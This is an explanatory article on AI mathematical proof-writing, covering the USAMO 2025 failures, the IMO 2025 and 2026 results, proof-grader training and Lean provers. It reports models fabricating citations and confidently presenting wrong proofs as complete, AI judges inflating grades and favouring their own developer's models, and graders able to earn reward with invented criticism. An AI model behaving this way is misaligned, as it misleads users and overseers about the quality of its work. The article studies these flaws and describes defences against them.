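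The test was small, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably rank models within the stronger or the weaker group. The contrast with AIME also exaggerates how hard it is for models to write proofs, because USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems. Models that couldn't find the right idea would have failed in any format. But the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain why models invented citations, skipped steps by calling them trivial or presented wrong proofs confidently.

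### How rewarding right answers can teach bad arguments

Petrov and colleagues trace some of these behaviors to training on final answers. Many models put a boxed answer at the end of their solutions even when the problem only asked for a proof. On problem 5, which asks for all positive integers k with a certain property, QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies, but then decided it should give a single integer and boxed 2.

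Models also noticed patterns in small cases and asserted that they always held. GRPO could easily encourage this, because every part of an attempt shares the same advantage. Imagine eight attempts at a problem with a numerical answer:

- Three work out a few small cases, guess the pattern and get the right answer.
- One proves the pattern and gets the right answer.
- Four try to prove it, make a slip in the algebra and get the wrong answer.

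Half the attempts are right, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The guesses get as much credit as the proof. Guesses average +1 and attempts to prove the pattern average −0.6, so training pushes the model towards guessing.

The effect should be weaker when guesses rarely succeed, since finding the answer to a hard problem often requires sound reasoning. R1-Zero also learned to check its work without being directly rewarded for it. Petrov and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't train two otherwise identical models, one on answers and one on proofs. The models may instead have had too little practice writing complete proofs.

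Rewarding good proofs directly would require a reliable judge, and the language models of early 2025 were not reliable enough. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem, then asked them to grade the same proofs. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini gave credit for unjustified steps and inflated some totals about twentyfold. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini was closer to the human grades overall but favored solutions by OpenAI's models. It gave o1-pro 12.8 points, while the human graders gave it 1.2. A model trained on any of these judges' grades could have earned high rewards for wrong proofs. Even so, by July 2025 general language models were writing proofs good enough for an IMO gold medal.

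## July 2025 and July 2026: natural-language proofs reach gold, then full marks

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a general language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Both models solved the first five problems and scored no points on the sixth. They wrote their proofs in prose, without tools or internet access, under the same time limit as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours.

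A score of 35 was the threshold for gold. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, five of them with full marks, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). Another 46 students scored 35.

IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria they used for the students. Luong and Lockhart quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". OpenAI hired three former IMO medalists, who graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Both companies published their proofs.

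### What the companies disclosed

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering. Google calls this parallel thinking. For the IMO, the team also trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. They gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to math problems and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

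Google did not publish the hints, the collection or how much computation the model used. Its announcement is also unclear about whether the model could consult the collection during the contest or had only learned from it beforehand. The difference matters when comparing the model with students, who can't bring notes.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the posts in which Alexander Wei and Noam Brown announced the result. They described an experimental reasoning model that OpenAI had not built specifically for the IMO. Wei credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", and Brown said new techniques had made the model much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify.

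That obstacle had limited earlier reasoning models, since an IMO proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. OpenAI has not explained how it scored proofs during training, which is probably the most important missing detail. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports criticism of OpenAI's lack of transparency about the model.

The team gave a few more details in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The core team was just Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, though they relied on many colleagues' work. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the final push lasted about two months. The model worked on a problem for hours, and the team also ran computation in parallel using what Brown called a multi-agent component, which he declined to describe further.

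The IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version of the contest, but OpenAI chose to write its proofs in prose. Wei's reason was that people can approach far more of the world's problems with informal reasoning than they can formalize.

Wei also compared how long skilled people need for different tasks: seconds for a grade-school problem, about 10 minutes for an AIME question, 90 minutes for an IMO problem and perhaps 1,500 hours for a piece of research. Brown pointed out that moving to longer tasks makes models slower to test, since a model that has to think for a month to solve a problem also takes a month to test. This matters for the compression argument because AI developers may have to wait for slow experiments even in mathematics.

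### Five manageable problems and a very hard one

Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, to argue that the 2025 IMO was a poor test of AI progress. Chen rates a very easy IMO problem 5 and a "brutal" one 50.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
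| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Trying the obvious substitutions |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Working through cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Following the obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that period were rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The new models had no problem of similar difficulty to attempt, because the ratings jumped from 25 to 50.

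Problem 1 was the easiest for people, but no public model solved it. It concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1, which form a triangle with n points along each side. A solver must cover all the points with n different lines and determine how many of those lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. So at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves the same puzzle for a triangle one size smaller, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3, where it is easy to check by hand that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

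Chen's solution makes the reduction in one sentence, while the two experimental models used paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects they needed the algebra because they lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of non-overlapping rectangular tiles needed to leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and each column of a 2025 × 2025 grid.

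The natural first idea is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Here it is on a 4 × 4 grid, with a dot for each uncovered square and a letter for each tile, next to a better arrangement:

```
.  A  A  A        A  .  B  B
B  .  C  C        A  C  C  .
D  D  .  E        .  C  C  D
F  F  F  .        E  E  .  D

6 tiles           5 tiles
```

On an n × n grid, the diagonal arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 when n is 2025. This is the minimum for n = 1, 2 and 3, so a solver who extends the pattern from these cases gets the wrong answer. The pinwheel on the right first saves a tile at n = 4, and larger versions save many more, which brings the minimum for n = 2025 down to 2,112.

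Proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is a separate difficulty, and nothing in the question points to the sequences used in the proof. Let a be the length of the longest sequence of uncovered squares in which each lies below and to the right of the one before, and let b be the length of the longest sequence that goes down and to the left. A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres implies that ab is at least n, so for n = 2025 the sum a + b must be at least 90. The solver then has to show that any arrangement needs at least n + a + b − 3 tiles, which gives 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

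Epoch AI infers that no language model even found the number 2,112, because none earned the one point that the website MathArena would have given for a suitable arrangement. OpenAI's model used a lot of computation on the problem and eventually returned "No answer". Wei thought that hard combinatorics problems often require leaps of insight, while models do better when they can reach a proof through many small steps.

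The empty answer to problem 6 may have been significant because models at the USAMO in March had presented nearly all their failed proofs as complete. According to Wei, the ability to recognize failure was one of the early signs that encouraged the team. But the empty answer is only one example, and OpenAI didn't publish how often the model recognized its failures in other tests.

Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals mainly showed an improvement in reliability. The advance was in submitting one solution to each of five problems with no logical gap in any of them. Proofs of this difficulty weren't new, since Google had already announced in May that a version of Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. For research, better reliability may be more useful than the ability to solve harder problems, because it saves time on checking.

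### Disputes about the result

On the day OpenAI announced its score, Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students. He imagined a team leader who changes the contest conditions but still has the students write the solutions. The leader might give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computers and textbooks. The leader might also let all six students work together, suggest promising approaches, submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody solved anything. Students who would normally struggle to win bronze might then reliably reach gold.

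Tao said he wouldn't comment on any self-reported score whose method had not been disclosed in advance, and he was not criticizing one particular result. In 2024, people had mainly complained that AlphaProof got extra time and rewritten questions. Neither complaint applied in 2025, but both companies ran computation in parallel, which is a little like having a team work on each problem, and Google gave its model hints.

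Even a small hint can make a problem easier. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one commenter said that including the number 6 in a prompt for problem 4 would be cheating. The problem asks which numbers can start a certain infinite sequence, and every valid starting number is a multiple of 6. Google described its hints as general, which suggests they were less specific than that, but nobody outside the company could check.

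If a program makes a hundred attempts and a person chooses which one to submit, the person supplies the judgment that models had lacked in March. The choice is part of what the program can do only if the program makes it. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* cites an AFP report that the organizers couldn't confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

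These objections weaken the comparison with students much more than the evidence that AI can write such proofs. Most teenagers would still score close to zero even with a week, five teammates and some general advice. A company using a model for research can also run as many copies as it can afford, so parallel computation is a realistic advantage in that setting. The number of failed attempts before a correct proof also doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

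The grading caused a separate argument. The anonymous coordinator wrote that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. The coordinator said that this differed from the IMO's normal marking process and that no formal rules governed AI participation. The coordinator also pointed out that students' marks are published even if they score zero, while AI entrants' marks were not.

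Google said in its announcement that the IMO had confirmed the submitted answers were complete and correct, but that the review did not extend to "validating our system, processes, or underlying model". OpenAI's score depended on graders it had chosen and paid. The published proofs offer some reassurance about both results. A commenter who read the two companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 expected all of them to get full marks, although they were very wordy and one of OpenAI's proofs kept repeating itself.

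OpenAI's proofs were strange to read. One step includes "So cannot. So indeed:" just before its conclusion. Wei called the style "a little atrocious", and the team considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite the proofs before publication, but posted the originals for transparency.

OpenAI was also criticized for the timing of its announcement, though this dispute had no bearing on whether the proofs were correct. It announced its result on July 19, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, said that AI developers working with the IMO had agreed to wait until July 28 to keep attention on the students. Brown replied that OpenAI had not been part of that agreement and that the IMO had approached it only about the Lean contest. He said the team had consulted a board member before the announcement, who asked them to wait until after the ceremony,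 and they did. Google announced its result on July 21. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said it had waited for official verification and the IMO's permission.

### Getting gold-level proofs from a public model

Neither company released its IMO model at the time, and publicly available models did much worse. MathArena tests models on contest problems as soon as they appear, before they can enter the training data. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the top models scored slightly less than 40 percent on the 2025 IMO. Even this required considerable computation. According to Epoch AI, MathArena had the model write 32 candidates for each solution it graded, then judge them against one another in a knockout tournament.

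Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (2025), got much more out of one of these public models without training it further. They used a loop:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions that value rigor above reaching an answer.
2. The model reviews and improves its own draft. The limit on how long Gemini could reason in one go was too short for many IMO problems, so this step also gave it more time.
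3. With a different prompt, the model acts as a strict grader. It goes through the proof line by line and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps, where a claim may be true but lacks justification.
4. The model rechecks the list, since some of the alleged errors may not be real.
5. The model repairs the proof, and the new version goes back to the grader.

The loop accepts a proof once it has passed the grader five times in a row, and abandons it if serious errors persist through ten rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about 32 percent in MathArena's test, solved problems 1 to 5 with this procedure. In a later version of the paper, Huang and Yang report that Grok 4 and GPT-5 also solved five of the six problems in the same loop. When the system instead chose the best of 32 candidates, Grok 4 scored 21 percent and GPT-5 scored 38 percent.

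The first version included hints to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang argued that such hints mainly save computation, because a larger system could assign different standard methods to different copies of the model. This seems right for induction, which is one of the first things any contestant would try. Epoch AI noted that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified, and the problems were already public when Huang and Yang ran their system.

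It is easy to see why requiring several passes could help so much. Suppose that only one in a hundred of a model's proofs is right, and that its grader passes 90 percent of right proofs and 10 percent of wrong ones. Among the proofs that pass a single check, only about 8 percent are right:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08.

A mediocre grader can filter out nearly all the bad proofs if the loop requires five passes and the checks are independent. A correct proof's chance of being accepted falls from 0.9 to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, while a wrong proof's chance falls from 0.1 to 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. As a result, 99.8 percent of the accepted proofs are correct.

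In practice the checks aren't independent. A model that tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake may overlook it five times. Repetition corrects random grading errors, but fixing systematic ones requires a better grader.

### Training a model to judge proofs

In November 2025, DeepSeek published a detailed method for doing this, along with the resulting model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), by Zhihong Shao, Yuxiang Luo and colleagues, describes a grader, a check on the grader, and a generator that writes the proofs.

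The team began with about 17,500 contest problems that require proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote solutions, and experts marked a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to describe the problems in a proof and then give it a mark. If the expert's mark was s and the grader's was s′, the reward was

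1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader that gave 1 to a proof the expert had marked 0.5 would therefore earn 0.5.

Under this reward, the grader can earn full credit for giving a bad proof the right mark even if the errors it reports don't exist. Training on final answers has the same weakness. A generator that learned from such criticism would change parts of the proof that were already correct.

To close the loophole, the team trained another model to check the grader's criticism. It judges whether the errors that the grader reports exist and whether they justify the mark. The team multiplied the grader's reward by the checking model's score, so the grader gets little reward for a correct mark with an invented reason. With this change, the average quality of the grader's criticism, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's marks remained as accurate as before.

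The generator writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof in the grader's format. Its reward combines the two:

R = 0.76 × (mark for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the assessment).

The accuracy term uses the same standards as the grader's own training, including the check for invented errors. For clear-cut cases, assuming the criticism is otherwise sound, the rewards work out as follows:

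| Proof | Generator's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the real error identified | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

A generator gets the least reward for presenting a flawed proof as correct. If it can't solve a problem, it still gets some reward for identifying where its proof fails, and it gets more if it can find the error and fix it before submitting. Ordinary training on final answers gives no such incentive, because a wrong answer gets no reward whether or not the model expresses doubt. OpenAI may have used a similar method to get its "No answer" on problem 6, but it hasn't said.

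As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and a grader trained on the old ones starts to miss them. Asking experts to mark ever harder proofs would be slow, so the team had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the checking model to confirm the errors it reported. If enough of the low marks were confirmed, the proof got the lowest of them. If no reported error was confirmed, it got full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and in the last two rounds of training this process replaced human marking. The team then used the newly marked proofs to train a better grader.

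For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the proofs with the best average marks and writes new versions of each, using several of the criticisms it received. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student had scored 90. The problems from both contests had already been public for months, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores on new problems would be. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

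The method can still reward a model for a flawed proof that another model accepts, a risk that DeepSeek had avoided when it trained R1. The check on the grader reduces this risk, but a proof whose flaw both the grader and the checking model miss can still receive full marks and enter the training data as an example of a correct proof. Lean's kernel has no comparable weakness, but DeepSeek's approach has the advantage that nobody has to formalize the problems first.

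### July 2026: full marks

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai, and this time AI systems solved all six problems. RedNote, the Chinese company behind the social media app Xiaohongshu, was the first to announce a perfect score, for its model dots-note-3.0. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the model was the lightest of three in its family. The company said it would release the model openly. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia the same week. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

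The organizers seem to have responded to some of the complaints from 2025. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on AFP's reporting, reports that companies had to submit solutions by a deadline and received the problems only after the students had sat the exam. RedNote said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention, that the IMO's organizers graded its solutions, and that its score was the first perfect one by a language model under the official process. The article also gives Huawei's score but doesn't identify the grader. These rules address human help and selective reporting better than the 2025 arrangements did, but they don't remove the difference in computing power between AI systems and students.

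Companies no longer needed an unreleased research model to get such a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published eight days after the contest, describes one of the more careful tests. The model had no tools and no surrounding program to organize its work. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, with a limit of 256,000 tokens each. One attempt reached the limit and had to be repeated with less reasoning.

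Three AI models then graded the solutions against marking schemes that another model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. A proof counted only if all three accepted it, and they accepted all 24. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, so their agreement alone would not be very convincing. But human experts also graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

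A year earlier, the best public model had scored less than 40 percent, even when it could choose among 32 candidate answers. The 2026 paper was different but doesn't seem to have been easier, since students needed only 29 points for gold, compared with 35 in 2025. All four attempts at every problem succeeded, which suggests that the perfect score wasn't luck. IMO papers can now measure little about the strongest models except how cheaply they solve the problems.

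Others reported similar scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and all four had scored 42. InternetUA's account of the post doesn't mention who graded the solutions, so the claim is hard to assess.

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, published a fuller record, including the models' solutions and the cost of each run. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives these results for eight models:

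| Model | Score | Points on problems 1–6 | Cost of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | $2.39 |
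| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | $0.23 |

Only AI models graded these proofs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each one without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The judges had marking schemes and reference solutions, some in Lean. AI judges had improved a great deal since March 2025, but Cline doesn't compare these marks with human graders' marks. Kimi K3's 35 is also seven points below the score Das reported for it, which shows how much a score can depend on the setup or the marking.

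The headline price of 12 cents calls for even more caution because it covers only the best run. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, which no student can do. DeepSeek V4 Flash also completely solved only three problems, the same number as GLM 5.2. Its other nine points were partial credit on problems 2, 3 and 6, where AI judges have the most room to be generous. If a stricter marker had taken off two points, the model would have earned silver instead of gold.

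## 2025: formal provers reach gold level and master the Putnam competition

ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, write their proofs in Lean. Each also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, although one of them finished its fifth proof after the deadline. Seed-Prover writes a whole proof and then repairs it, while Aristotle searches for a proof step by step.

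### Two ways to write a Lean proof

Lean checks each tactic from a stepwise prover such as AlphaProof before the prover generates the next, so it catches mistakes immediately. But a stepwise prover needs a search program to manage the branches, and its steps can easily depart from an overall plan. A whole-proof prover can follow a plan more easily, but a single error makes the proof fail.

Neither whole-proof nor stepwise provers had a clear lead at first. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) lists a whole-proof model that solved 57.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts at each, and a stepwise model that solved 58.5 percent with up to 76,800 search steps. These budgets are hard to compare because one whole proof can contain dozens of tactics.

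A rejected proof still provides information, because Lean reports where it went wrong. If the last two lines of the `swap` proof shown earlier were exchanged, Lean would report an error at `exact h.left`. Everything before the first error is valid. Kim and Yun used this in training by scoring the tactics before the first error differently from those after it. This raised one prover's miniF2F score from 56.7 to 59.2 percent.

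### Planning, thinking and repairing

Early whole-proof models wrote very short proofs. Ospanov and colleagues put the longest miniF2F proof by the first Goedel-Prover at about ten lines. Kimina-Prover, which appeared in April 2025, could write proofs a few hundred lines long.

Kimina-Prover alternates between reasoning in ordinary language and writing fragments of Lean, then assembles the final proof. According to slides from ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, its developers began teaching it this pattern with about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During reinforcement learning, they kept only attempts that contained Lean fragments covering the final code, because otherwise the model tended to abandon the format. The model solved 80.7 percent of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem.

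The same month, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, described a way to teach planning using problems that were too hard for their small prover to solve in one go:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, thinks through the problem in prose. It then writes an outline in Lean, in which each intermediate claim ends in `sorry`.
2. The small prover, with 7 billion parameters, tries to prove each claim. It can use the earlier claims as assumptions.
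3. If it proves them all, a program inserts the proofs into the outline to make a complete proof.
4. The team pairs this proof with DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning and trains a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, on the pair.

This method, called subgoal decomposition, produced only a few hundred examples, but they were enough to start reinforcement learning. Each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model's proofs often departed from its plan, so the team added a reward at that stage for including every planned claim in the proof.

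The finished model can also write Lean directly, without reasoning first, so comparing its two modes shows how much the reasoning helps. With 8,192 attempts, it solved 88.9 percent of miniF2F with reasoning and 78.3 percent without. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts, it solved 49 problems with reasoning and 16 without. The reasoning made its answers about nine times as long.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added self-correction. When Lean rejects a proof, the model receives the proof, its earlier reasoning and the error messages, and can try up to two more times. This raised the score of the larger, 32-billion-parameter model from 88.1 to 90.4 percent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, and from 43 to 57 problems on PutnamBench.

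This gain depended on the error messages. When the team removed them but still asked the model to revise its proof, it did significantly worse. With a longer context and up to five revisions per attempt, the model solved 92.7 percent of miniF2F in 32 attempts per problem, compared with 92.2 percent in 8,192 attempts without revision. Including revisions, it wrote at most 192 proofs per problem, about a fortieth of the number it wrote without revision.

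The team also turned failed proofs into training problems. A Lean tactic called `extract_goal` copies an unproved goal into a separate statement, which is usually easier to prove than the original theorem. Since the goal may be false, the team added its negation to the training set too.

A further problem was that reinforcement learning made the model's attempts increasingly alike. Its pass@1 score rose, but its pass@32 score fell, because 32 similar attempts are little better than one. The team restored some variety by averaging the model's parameters before training, θ₀, with those after it, θ:

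θ_final = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

Goedel-Prover-V2 also has an 8-billion-parameter version, which scored 84.6 percent on miniF2F with 32 attempts. DeepSeek's model, about 80 times as large, scored 82.4 percent. But the small model had learned from proofs that DeepSeek's models wrote, so the result is stronger evidence that a small model can learn this ability from other models than that it could have developed it alone.

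### Seed-Prover: a store of lemmas

An intermediate claim usually exists only inside the proof that contains it. Seed-Prover makes each one a separate lemma. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a trivial sum, and the example below works in the same way. The usual style is:

```lean
theorem total : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  have first : 2 + 1 = 3 := by norm_num
  have second : 3 + 1 = 4 := by norm_num
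  linarith [first, second]
```

Seed-Prover would write:

```lean
lemma first : 2 + 1 = 3 := by norm_num

lemma second : 3 + 1 = 4 := by norm_num

theorem total : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
  linarith [first, second]
```

The tactics `norm_num` and `linarith` do routine calculations and linear arithmetic. The mathematics is identical, but Lean can now check each lemma independently. If the main proof fails, the system keeps the lemmas it has proved and can reuse them in a different attempt. For each hard problem, it stores every lemma with its proof, difficulty and dependencies.

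Seed-Prover has three settings. In the light setting, it makes 8 to 16 attempts and revises each one up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of what it has tried. This takes an hour or two. Seed-Prover proved problem 2 from the 2022 IMO this way, but needed 8,192 attempts without revision.

The medium setting adds a second loop. When the main attempt proposes a lemma but can't prove it, the system starts a separate light search for that lemma. If the search succeeds, the main attempt continues and can use the lemma. The finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines.

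The heavy setting starts by exploring the problem without a plan. For a problem about an unknown function, for example, the system might conjecture that the function is periodic, or that it never takes the same value twice. It generates about 5,000 such conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one with a light search. It adds the ones it proves to the store and uses them to generate new conjectures. After several days the store holds thousands of facts, and the system passes a few hundred of the most promising to the medium setting. The lemmas that were hardest to prove were often crucial.

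ByteDance took part in the 2025 IMO by official invitation. Experts translated the problems into Lean, and a general language model proposed answers where a problem asked for one. A separate geometry program, built on the same principles as AlphaGeometry, solved problem 2 within two seconds of receiving the translation. Seed-Prover proved problem 5 in the medium setting and problems 3 and 4 in the heavy one. It finished problem 1 after the July 18 deadline. The four proofs completed on time are worth 28 points, the same as DeepMind's total in 2024. The late proof would have raised the score to 35, enough for gold.

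### Aristotle: searching with a plan

Aristotle's search resembles AlphaProof's and also works first on whichever subgoal looks hardest. *Aristotle* (Achim, Best and colleagues, 2025) describes several additions. Its network has more than 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion, and reasons in prose before each step. It also records its plan in comments in the proof, which it can read later. The search merges equivalent positions, so two routes to the same position share their results. It can also try to prove each goal's negation, which lets it abandon false goals.

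A second component plans the proof:

1. A language model writes an informal proof.
2. It rearranges the proof into a series of lemmas, each with a very short proof.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean.
4. Lean checks that the statements are well formed, and the model corrects any errors.

The search then tries to prove the lemmas and finally the theorem. If it fails, the model revises the plan based on which lemmas the search proved. The search may have failed because the original strategy was wrong or because some steps were too large. Aristotle also retrains its network on its attempts at the problem, much as AlphaProof did.

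The third component is a geometry solver called Yuclid, which is up to 500 times as fast as the first AlphaGeometry's engine. It can do linear algebra with squared lengths as well as with lengths and ratios. Many facts about right angles then become linear equations, since AB is perpendicular to CD exactly when

AC² + BD² = AD² + BC².

Aristotle proved problems 1 to 5. As with Seed-Prover, people translated the problem statements and a language model suggested the answers, but the system translated its own lemmas. Harmonic didn't give solving times or mention a deadline in its account of the contest. The company announced its result on July 28, when the agreed waiting period reportedly ended, so the announcement date doesn't show when Aristotle finished.

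Problem 1, the puzzle about sunny lines, was among the hardest for formal provers. A drawing makes it obvious that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, but this is cumbersome to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic argument about permutations that leave nothing in its original place.

### Seed-Prover 1.5: one lemma at a time

In December 2025, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a prover that checks its work in Lean after each lemma, rather than after every tactic or only after a whole proof. The prover can also search Mathlib and run Python programs, and it learned when to use these tools through reinforcement learning. As training progressed, it solved more problems with fewer tool calls, down from about 15 per problem to about 10.

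Two other models plan the prover's work. One writes a proof in prose, and the other turns that proof into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas. The prover attempts each lemma. If it can't prove one, the system writes a new prose proof for that lemma and divides the lemma into smaller ones. If it disproves one, the system revises the outline.

ByteDance ran the new system on the 2025 IMO problems:

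| Problem | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy setting, after the deadline | 16.5 hours |
| 2 | 2 seconds (geometry program) | 36 seconds (geometry program) |
| 3 | Heavy setting | 5 hours |
| 4 | Heavy setting | 8 hours |
| 5 | Medium setting | 1 hour |
| 6 | Not solved | Not solved |

The paper rules out that these problems leaked into the training data, but this is hard to be sure of because solutions had been online for five months. Even so, only problems 2 and 5 took less than four and a half hours, the time students get for three problems.

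### From one Putnam problem to all of them

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 640 Putnam problems formalized by hand. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark to Lean users that July, the provers his team had tested could solve only one of the Lean problems. In early 2025, the prover STP solved eight, with 3,200 attempts at each problem.

Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that a prover called Aleph had solved every problem in the benchmark by August 25, 2026. The company reports an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, or roughly $50,000 for the whole benchmark. The most expensive proof cost $1,469. Logical Intelligence had compared two earlier scores, 637 and 668, with the public leaderboards of December 22, 2025, and January 6, 2026, respectively. The table uses those dates for the two scores.

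| Date | System | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best prover tested at launch | 1 of 640 | 0.2% |
| Early 2025 | STP | 8 of 644 | 1.2% |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | 7.4% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover, medium setting | 331 of 657 | 50% |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 644 | 13% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 88% |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 95% |
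| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99% |
| June 2026 | Pythagoras-Prover | 93 of 672 | 14% |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% |

All these scores are for the full Lean set, which grew from 640 to 672 problems as its maintainers updated it. That 5 percent growth can't explain much of the change in scores. DeepSeek, though, ran only the 649 problems that worked with its version of Lean, and Lin and colleagues credit its model with 47 solutions, not 49. AlphaProof isn't in the table because its 56 percent score is for only the held-out part of the benchmark, although *Seed-Prover 1.5* wrongly describes it as a score on the full set.

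The systems also used very different amounts of computation. Goedel-Prover-V2 made 184 attempts per problem, with corrections. Seed-Prover used the equivalent of 18 days on one Nvidia H20 chip for each problem, and version 1.5 used 10 days. Leang, Zhao and colleagues designed Pythagoras-Prover for modest computing budgets (*Pythagoras-Prover*, 2026). The model in the table, which is open and has 32 billion parameters, solved only seven more problems than Goedel-Prover-V2 had ten months earlier. Research groups without large budgets therefore had access to much less of the progress than the top of the leaderboard suggests.

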